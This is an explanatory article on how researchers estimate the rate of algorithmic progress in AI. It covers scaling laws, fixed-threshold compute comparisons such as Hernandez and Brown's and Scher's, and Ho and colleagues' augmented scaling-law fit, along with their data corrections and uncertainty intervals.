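# How the Rate of Algorithmic Progress in AI Is Estimated

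## What is being estimated, and why the estimates differ so much

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the resources a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, not counting savings from better hardware. If a developer can match a two-year-old model with a tenth of the computation, algorithmic progress over those two years was a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an ongoing collection from a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, also includes better data and better training techniques in the term. Most published estimates do the same, because it is seldom possible to tell from a list of finished models whether algorithms, data or training techniques produced the improvement.

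Forecasters want the rate because it bears on how soon a small laboratory can repeat what a large one did last year, and on whether AI could speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated that feedback loop 200,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from the range that published evidence allows. Progress kept accelerating, with no new chips or researchers, in 49% of the runs. In the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress this never happened; in the fastest fifth it happened 85% of the time. No other input mattered nearly as much, and on no other do existing estimates disagree so widely, by about a factor of ten. (The rate Tadepalli most needs concerns the cost of running models, but direct evidence on that is so thin that he pools it with estimates from training.)

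### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For a dense transformer, the kind of language model in which every parameter works on every piece of text, a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it trains on. The 6 comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through the model takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes roughly twice as many, for a total of about 6N per token. The formula 6ND leaves out a usually small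 part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. For Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, it gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Loss measures a model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came, in units called nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla has a perplexity of 7.16, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among seven options. Its loss is the natural logarithm of 7.16, or 1.97 nats. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss describes the raw model and does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to solve science problems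 and write code. An estimate based on loss therefore does not measure progress in that stage.

What ties loss to compute is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The one behind much of this literature comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. A, B and E are fitted constants.

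Those constants were hard to estimate correctly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data on 240 of the original training runs from the colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, where the original fit had 1.69, 0.34 and 0.28. The original optimiser had stopped too early because the code averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, and rounding β in the printed paper made the fit worse. The corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, which matches how Chinchilla was trained, while the original constants imply about 70. The original fit used over 400 controlled runs from one laboratory, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress usually rely on fewer data points of much worse quality.

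With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss on text like its training data is also about 1.97 nats (the match with WikiText is a coincidence). Of this, 1.82 is irreducible, and the model's finite size and finite training data add about 0.08 each. This leaves little loss to remove, and adding compute removes it slowly. Doubling the compute and splitting it well between parameters and data would lower the loss by only 0.018 nats.

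### A curve that shifts to the left

When performance is plotted against the logarithm of training compute, models built with the same recipe fall on a rising curve. More compute moves a developer along the curve, while a better recipe shifts the whole curve to the left, so that each level of performance takes less compute to reach. Anson Ho of Epoch AI defines progress by the size of that shift. His survey, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is the fullest guide to the published estimates.

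For a single innovation, the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate it. Researchers train two models with the same compute, C, one with the innovation and one without. They then estimate the compute, C′, that the old method would need to match the performance of the model with the innovation. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the compute, the gain is 5. In practice, researchers can often establish only a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20, but measuring it more exactly would require a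 bigger model of the old kind.

Effective compute is the compute a developer physically uses multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2014 and 2023 better methods did as much for language models as 22,000 times more compute would have done. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, which implies that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. However, the paper cautions that no pair of models in its data shows an efficiency gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

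One can read the shifted curve horizontally, as less compute for the same score, or vertically, as a better score for the same compute. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. The vertical gain looks small, with perplexity on WikiText-103 falling from 7.75 to 7.16, or about 0.08 nats of loss. Some of that gain may not be real, since a larger training set is more likely to contain the test text. For the horizontal gain, Ho and colleagues calculate that the new way of dividing compute between parameters and data cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time.

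Converting a vertical gain in capability into a horizontal saving in compute means dividing by the slope of the curve. If capability rises by k points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and new methods lift the curve by Δb points a year, the yearly efficiency factor is e^(Δb/k). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one capability scale, gets k = 0.18 and Δb = 0.30 when it takes the slope from Meta's first LLaMA models, which gives a factor of about 5 a year (95% interval 2 to 10). With LLaMA 2, the values are 0.20 and 0.26, and the factor is about 4 (1 to 10). When the slope is gentle, a small error in measured performance becomes a large error in compute. For a model like Chinchilla, misjudging the loss by 0.01 nats means misjudging the equivalent compute by about 45%.

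All of this assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that an innovation gives the same gain at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with scale, and a rate of progress means little unless the scale is specified. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures, in which an innovation gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25 FLOP.

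### Halving times and yearly factors

Some authors report how long it takes for the required compute to halve, others the factor by which it falls in a year, and others that yearly fall in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten). Each figure can be converted into the others. A halving time of H months is a factor of 2^(12/H) a year, and the base-10 logarithm of that factor is the number of OOMs a year. The last column below shows how fast differences that look modest compound.

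| Halving time | Factor per year | OOMs per year | Factor after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.68 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 0.45 | 181 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 2 months | 60 | 1.8 | about 780 million |

The headline estimate from Ho and colleagues is a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This converts to progress by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The ends of the interval swap places because a shorter halving time means faster progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the physical compute behind leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 OOMs a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 14-fold annual growth in effective compute.

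### Why the published rates are so far apart

Nearly all yearly rates come from observational studies, which use models that other people trained and reported. For each model, the analyst needs its training compute, a measure of its performance and its release date. The analyst can then pick a performance level and track how the least compute used to reach it falls over time, or fit a formula that relates compute, performance and time across the whole sample. These studies cover models the field actually built, but developers tended to adopt better methods and use more compute at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experimental studies avoid this problem by training models with and without a given innovation, usually at a tiny scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of well-known innovations and could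 account for a total gain of less than 10-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain found by the observational method. Its largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, while Chinchilla used more than half a million times as much, and much of the dispute is over whether such small runs can settle the question.

Even taken alone, the observational studies leave the rate very uncertain. In Ho's survey for Epoch AI, the error bars on pretraining estimates run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The central values are closer together: 3 times a year in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, 3 in a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, 6 in the study that put benchmarks on a common scale, and a median of 16 in work by Aaron Scher. Scher's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is the source of the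 60 in the table above. It estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, and it measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model already had.

Ho's first explanation is thin data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a long trend, so a trend may be estimated from only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that month to a full year implies that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Nobody believes that figure, but the same arithmetic also produces less extreme estimates, where the problem is harder to spot.

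Even with more and better data, the studies would still measure different things. An estimate based on next-word prediction on Wikipedia text need not match one based on exam questions, and an estimate in operations need not match one in dollars. The estimates also depend on the assumptions in their statistical models. For example, Ho assumed in 2024 that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. None of the estimates on his chart fully captures post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, because too few developers publish how much compute they spend on it.

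Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He holds it loosely and admits that it might change from day to day. In the same month, February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave a factor of 3 a year in the *International AI Safety Report* and said that studies could not rule out anything from 2 to 6. Ho belonged to that report's writing group. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the 3 comes from older language-model data and leaves out most post-training. But a policymaker who read only one of them would have a very different picture of the next five years from a policymaker who read only the other.

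Ho also raises a problem with his own guess of ten times a year. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so the guess implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two models whose designs are not very different. He suspects that some of the gain appears only at large scale, and that much of the rest comes from better data, including text that other models wrote. The size of the gain from such text depends on which compute is counted. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only because the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

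## Counting the compute needed to reach a fixed score

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress needs no theory of how performance depends on compute. An analyst picks a score on some test and finds the first model that reached it. From the later models that also reach it, the analyst keeps only those that used less training compute than every model before them. These record-setters go on a chart of compute, on a logarithmic scale, against release date, and a regression puts a straight line through them:

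log₁₀ C = a − st

C is a record-setter's training compute, t is its release date in years, and a sets the height of the line. The slope, s, is the rate of progress in OOMs a year. The line can only start once a model has reached the score, so the method measures catch-up progress.

### AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute

The founding study is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Its threshold was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet is the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. When Hernandez and Brown trained it themselves, the right label was among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time.

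Papers usually reported a network's final accuracy, not the compute it needed to match AlexNet's. So Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the networks, using public code with few changes to its default settings. They counted each network's compute up to the first epoch (one pass through the 1.28 million training images) in which it matched AlexNet's accuracy. To calculate this compute, they multiplied the operations per image by the images per epoch and the number of epochs. They counted the operations per image with a software tool and checked its counts against other methods for several networks.

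EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed half as many operations per image as AlexNet and 4 epochs instead of 90, so it took 44 times less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 2.6 times as many operations per image but only 8 epochs, for a 4.3-fold reduction in compute. Three other networks set records for low compute between those two. The remaining ten in the sample don't affect the fitted trend line. One of them, VGG-11, ends up more accurate than AlexNet but took 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. On the fitted line, the compute needed halves every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain over the seven years between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0.

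Small changes to the training schedule made a large difference to the measured efficiency of individual networks. Under the standard schedule, many of them matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold. Making the cut gradual often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, though final accuracy hardly changed. The total gain also depends on how long AlexNet itself was trained. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If its developers had stopped at 62, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, which lowers the yearly factor over seven years by only about 5%.

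Some biases lower the estimate. Developers tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for passing AlexNet quickly. When Hernandez and Brown shrank one of them, ResNet-50, to a more suitable size, it became 2.1 times as efficient at the task. But they also counted only the final training run, which raises the estimate. EfficientNet's design, for example, came partly from an automated search over architectures, and the 44-fold estimate leaves out the compute for that search.

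As a check, they raised the threshold to ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9% and got a halving time of 17 months. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the threshold, and the close match surprised them. But the 17-month figure comes from a single comparison, between ResNet-50 and a version of EfficientNet.

Translation gave a much faster rate. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train for English-to-French translation. The smaller version of the original transformer, three years later, used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in all and, according to its developers, reached Seq2Seq's level about 20% of the way through training:

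4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

A 61-fold saving in three years means the compute needed halved about every six months, or fell by a factor of about 4 a year. This estimate, too, uses only a start and an end point, and two points a short time apart can give an extreme rate. In the same study, a second training run of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, matched the original's skill two months later with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 15,000 in a year. Hernandez and Brown treat this case separately from the others because one research group did all the work and because changes to the game, which came about every two weeks, added to the compute the original run used.

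### The same method at three levels of loss

The choice of threshold is more of a concern for language models. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues took three well-known models as reference points and tracked the compute that later models used to reach a similar loss. Two models rarely have exactly the same loss, so they accepted any model whose loss fell within a band.

| Reference model | Band of loss (nats) | Halving time | Factor per year |
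|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1 |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3 |

The longest halving time in the table is 2.5 times the shortest, although only the reference level differs. The slowest and fastest rates come from the Megatron-LM and GPT-2 levels, which have overlapping bands and are nearly identical standards of performance.

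The Gopher band's width is also a problem. In the scaling law that the same paper fits to its data, loss falls roughly with the twentieth root of compute, so the two ends of the band are about 75-fold apart in compute. A later model at the lenient end could therefore look far more efficient than Gopher without any better algorithm. Ho and colleagues do not rely on the method, because the answer depends on the reference level and too few later models have known training compute. They use these figures only as a rough check on their statistical model, whose 8-month halving time falls between them.

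### Sixty times a year, or sixteen

In a 2025 study, Scher applied the method to recent models and got much higher rates. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates, correcting a few, and performance from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The index averages scores on ten tests. His main analysis covers models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to September 2025 and excludes those whose compute Epoch considers too uncertain. He set a threshold every five points on the index and fitted a separate line for each threshold.

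The table lists the nine lines that count towards his headline figure. For the last column, he dropped one record-setter at a time, identified the record-setters again without it, and refitted the line.

| Index score | Record-setters | OOMs per year | Factor per year | OOMs per year with one model dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16 | 0.96–1.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70 | 0.06–7.01 |
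| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11 | 0.90–1.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 9 | 0.89–1.52 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210 | 1.70–2.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17 | 1.13–1.41 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26 | 1.33–3.98 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 17 | 0.93–4.22 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000 | 3.52–5.32 |

Scher weighted each line by how much he trusted it, and gave no weight to the lines for thresholds of 50 and up, which have only two record-setters each. The weighted mean is 1.76 OOMs a year, a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. The median, which also includes the lines from 50 to 60, is 1.21 OOMs a year, a factor of 16.

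Most of the difference between 16 and 60 comes from one line, the one for the threshold at 45. Without it, the weighted mean drops to about 1.39 OOMs, a factor of 25. The line covers less than seven months and starts with Grok 3, an xAI model with a very large training budget. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with around a tenth of the compute, by Epoch's estimate. Scher points out that algorithms did not become ten times better in that week. Even without Grok 3, the line gives a rate of over 3,000 times a year.

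The short span between models causes the problem, as it did in the comparison of Grok 4 with GPT-5. A 1.5-fold error in one model's compute hardly matters over seven years, as with AlexNet. Between two models six months apart, the same error more than doubles the yearly factor, and between two models a month apart, it multiplies the factor by 130. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, the trend lines for thresholds of 50 and above started with Grok 4 in July 2025 and gave rates between about 10^8 and 10^16 times a year. Estimates at low thresholds are just as unreliable. At a threshold of 10, there are three record-setting models, and the rate ranged from 1.2 to ten million times a year depending on which one he dropped.

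Bad data can distort the estimate in the same way over longer periods. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong. Keeping only the model with the lowest compute at each date favours models whose compute has been underestimated. The lines for low scores also start at too much compute, and so fall too steeply, because the first model in the data to pass those scores is far better than it needs to be. GPT-4 scores 21.5 but is the first to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the weaker models before it, which used less compute, lack either a compute estimate or a score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

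Scher's defence is that no single model drives the overall result. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics say used too much compute for their ability, gives a weighted mean of 44 and leaves the median at 16. Keeping only the models with the most reliable compute estimates gives 47 and 13. This is good evidence that the typical line is steeper than 3 times a year, but rather weak evidence for 60 times a year. Bad lines can affect even the median, which jumps to 70 when he includes every model with a compute estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a median of about 10 and a range from 2 to 400 for the same method on its capability scale, and also treats the result as unreliable.

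For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an elevenfold reduction. On a trend where the compute needed falls 57-fold each year, a reduction of that size would take 7.1 months.

Scher expected the compute needed to reach a given score to fall by a factor of 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. He applied this to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training on about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and predicted that a year later the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A critic who thought his method unreliable still took the same data at face value and forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction by a factor of about 13. The two central forecasts differ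 by less than a factor of two.

### Are the later models really as good?

Using a fixed score means treating any two models that reach it as equally capable, which may be wrong when one is two years newer. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Either would raise a later model's score without a matching gain in ability, and the difference would be counted as saved compute. Scher accepts both as important limitations. Ho, in his survey for Epoch AI, guesses that benchmark tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast rates, since some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

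The choice of tests has a similar effect. The Intelligence Index leans towards recent benchmarks and tasks in which a model uses tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. Scher thinks this is an acceptable drawback of measuring the abilities people now care about, though he grants that this is different from measuring how little compute one would need to rebuild an older model's abilities.

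The sharpest disagreement is over reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Critics object that such a model swaps training compute for compute at the time of use, which the method does not count. In the Qwen pair, the newer model took one-eleventh as much compute to train, but it produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the newer model on the index cost about $38, roughly eleven times the $3.40 for the older model.

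He replies that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. He adds that running costs are usually too small to matter for dangerous uses, and cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. That is a fair answer for someone worried about what a criminal with a modest budget could do, but it is weaker for ordinary commercial tasks, where the running cost can decide whether anyone uses the model. The older models on Scher's chart don't have this problem, because training compute was then a reasonable stand-in for the whole cost.

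People disagree along similar lines about distillation, the technique behind DistilBERT. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, because their compute figures leave out the compute used for the larger teacher model. Scher includes them. He argues that existing models will normally help train later ones, so a measure of catching up should include that help. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so no exclusion can be complete. Scher did not run his analysis without distilled models, but he notes that adding them back changes the Rosetta Stone estimates little.

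His argument holds as long as the teacher model is available. Developers can cut off access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it stopped OpenAI employees from using Claude. Also, the fact that a copy took little compute to train is not evidence that anyone could have built the first model that way.

### Capabilities no earlier model had

For some purposes, catch-up progress is the right quantity to measure. Several proposals for governing AI, for example, would monitor training runs above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of catch-up progress from 3 to 60 times a year. It explains that regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. The compute needed for a given capability would fall by a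 factor of 100 in a little over four years at the lowest estimate, and in less than 14 months at the highest.

Catch-up rates can overstate or understate how fast the best models will improve. They may be too high because followers can learn from a leader's outputs and already know that the goal is possible. Ho's survey for Epoch AI describes this problem in terms of the shifted curve. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can let others reproduce its capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't let anyone reach higher capabilities with the same 10^25 FLOP.

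Hernandez and Brown thought their method was more likely to underestimate progress by a large factor than to overestimate it. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, and scaling up the methods of 2011 to do so might have taken an enormous amount of compute. The 44-fold figure excludes that saving because it measures progress only from AlexNet onward. They give the example of DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute, or more. They suggest that such first-time gains across the field might amount to a factor of 100 or more that their method cannot detect.

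Estimates of how much compute older kinds of model would have needed to reach the fixed score are necessarily guesses, because nobody trained versions large enough to find out. Hernandez and Brown suggest instead training these models at several affordable sizes, fitting a scaling law to the results, and extrapolating to the compute needed.

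## Fitting a scaling law with a term for time

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the rate found by tracking record-setters depends on the chosen score. Early kinds of model soon pass an easy score as compute grows, so algorithms seem to matter little. The same models might need an almost arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach a hard score, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. The choice of score alone can change the estimated rate about tenfold.

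The alternative is to fit one formula, with the date as a variable, to every model in the sample, good or mediocre. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did this for computer vision in 2022 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues then did the same for language models. Their estimate, that the compute needed falls by roughly a factor of 3 a year, is the one policy papers still quote.

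### Putting the date into the formula

The derivation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms make a model perform as if it had more parameters and more training data than it really has. They call these larger numbers the effective model size and the effective data:

N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference date. The unknowns are α′ and β′, the yearly growth rates of efficiency in the use of parameters and of data. Replacing N and D in the scaling law with N_eff and D_eff gives the augmented scaling law:

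L = E + (A/N^α_param) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Here α_param and β_data are the old exponents α and β renamed, α_year = α_param × α′, and β_year = β_data × β′. With N and D fixed, each of the two reducible parts of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage every year.

Effective model size has doubled when e^(α′T) = 2, which happens after T = ln 2/α′ years. Since α′ is α_year/α_param, and the same steps work for data, the two doubling times are:

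T_N = (α_param/α_year) · ln 2

T_D = (β_data/β_year) · ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6 · N_eff · D_eff, and it grows at the rate α′ + β′. A doubling time is ln 2 divided by a growth rate, so adding the rates means adding the reciprocals of the doubling times:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_C is the time it takes for effective compute to double while physical compute stays the same. It equals the time it takes for the physical compute needed for a given loss to halve.

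### 231 models and 90 candidate formulas

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models, mostly from published papers, and ran the tests themselves for 25 of them. They could use only the 231 models, dated 2012 to 2023, that had a perplexity score, a publication date, a parameter count and a training-set size. The scores come from WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which share the same test articles from Wikipedia, and from Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text. The sample leaves out distilled and compressed models, models that look up text while they run, and designs found by automated search, because these probably scale differently. The main analysis also keeps at most three models per paper, because models from the same paper are far from independent evidence. The paper on Meta's OPT models had supplied 14.

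The formula they fitted differs from the derived one in two ways. The constants A and B have separate values for each of the three test sets, because some text is harder to predict, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all three. They also set E, the irreducible loss, to zero because the data are too noisy to give a believable value for it.

They chose this formula from 15 versions, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that pulls the fitted constants towards zero unless the data support larger ones), which makes 90 candidates. They tested each candidate by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted the formula to all the models except one, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model in the sample. The chosen formula had a mean squared error of 0.0486. A version with a separate rate of progress for each test set did marginally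 better, at 0.0485, but it needs more constants and gives three rates instead of one. Versions with no term for the date did clearly worse, at 0.063 or more.

They estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They drew 100 new samples from the data at random, allowing repeats, refitted the formula to each, and looked at how much the answer varied.

A mean squared error of 0.0486 means the formula typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22 nats. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, which is a drop of about 0.1 nats in loss. The typical error on one model is therefore about as large as the effect of two years of progress, so the trend is visible only in a large sample.

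### From four constants to eight months

The first version of the paper, from early 2024, gives α_param = 0.068, α_year = 0.004, β_data = 0.040 and β_year = 0.036. With ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the doubling times are:

T_N = (0.068/0.004) × 0.693 ≈ 11.8 years

T_D = (0.040/0.036) × 0.693 ≈ 0.77 years, or 9.2 months

T_C = 1/(1/11.8 + 1/0.77) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.7 months

With these constants, doubling the training data shrinks the data part of the loss by 2.7%, while a year of algorithmic progress shrinks it by 3.5%. Almost all of the measured gain comes from more efficient use of data, though the sample gives a much more precise estimate of the combined rate than of its split between data and parameters.

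The median over the bootstrap draws is 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the draws from the ten candidates that predicted best gives 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. The pooled interval is wider because it includes uncertainty about which formula is right. Its lower end, 1.5 months, would mean a factor of 256 a year.

Ho and colleagues also calculated the doubling time numerically, because multiplying effective parameters by effective data doesn't account for whether the two are in a sensible proportion. They found the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss for a compute budget C, then did the same for 2C and calculated how much the loss fell. They then searched for the number of years of progress that would lower the loss by the same amount at the original budget. With the constants above, doubling the compute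 lowers the loss by 1.73% and a year of progress lowers it by 2.39%, so a doubling is equivalent to about 8.7 months of progress, the same as before. Over the bootstrap draws, this method gives 8.6 months (4.5 to 14.5).

The agreement between the two routes checks the arithmetic but does not test the assumptions. When N and D are in the best proportion and E is zero, the algebra makes the two routes agree almost perfectly, whatever the constants are.

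### The corrected data

Ho and colleagues rechecked their dataset and fixed the errors they found before the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024. The headline figure remained "approximately 8 months", but the halving times changed more than that suggests. The table gives median halving times in months for the main formula and its variants, before and after the corrections.

| Version of the analysis | First version | Published version |
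|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Several formulas pooled | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| All models from each paper, allowing for their similarity | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Data counted again on every pass | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Repeated passes count for less and less | 5.7 | 3.4 |
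| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 9.2 | 5.8 |

The last four rows concern the meaning of D. The main analysis counts the tokens in the training set once, however many times the model is trained on them, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. The most extreme entry, 1.7 months, has a 95% interval that includes the possibility of no progress, and Ho and colleagues suspect the single-pass assumption is at fault.

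In the first version, most of the variants gave estimates close to 8 months, which made the result look robust. After the corrections, they range from 1.7 to 7.5 months. The preferred formula now implies a factor of 3.9 a year, up from 2.7. The 95% interval for the pooled estimate widened to between 0.9 and 24.6 months, partly because Ho and colleagues changed the pooling to give more weight to disagreement between formulas. The abstract now gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year. Ho and colleagues add that there is reason to be sceptical of the fast end.

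The direct check against fixed levels of loss also changed. In the published version, the halving time at Megatron-LM's level of loss is 11.7 months instead of 14.9. The published version also drops the lines for GPT-2 and Gopher and adds one for ALiBi, another language model, with a halving time of 16.6 months. Both halving times are longer than every median in the table's last column. They fall inside the pooled interval, but the results of the direct check no longer lie on both sides of the statistical estimate, as they did in the first version.

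A simpler formula, which drops N and D and relates loss only to total compute and the date, gives very different halving times of 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues reject it with good reason, because it treats all ways of using the same amount of compute as equal. It implies that a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens of text should do as well as one with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They also say that it predicts far worse than the other formulas. That was true in the first version, where its error was 0.72 against 0.049 for the preferred formula. In the corrected results the errors are 0.055 and 0.047, so the case against it now rests mostly on the first argument.

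### The transformer and the factor of 22,000

To measure what the transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues added a dummy variable that equals 1 for the 103 transformers in the sample and 0 for the other 127 models, mostly recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. The variable reduces the whole predicted loss for transformers by a fixed proportion. In the first version, the reduction is estimated at 4.6% (95% interval 3.0 to 7.0). This corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 times (interval 3.3 to 45.7) for a budget of 10^25 FLOP, and slightly less at 10^22. Such a small reduction in loss corresponds to a large compute gain because loss falls very slowly with compute in this fit.

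A factor of 7.2 equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, or about a fifth of the total since 2014 on a logarithmic scale. After the data corrections, the gain is a factor of 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. The switch captures only persistent average differences between the two groups. Transformers also tend to do better on long passages, so the gain may depend on how much text is given to a model at once in the test.

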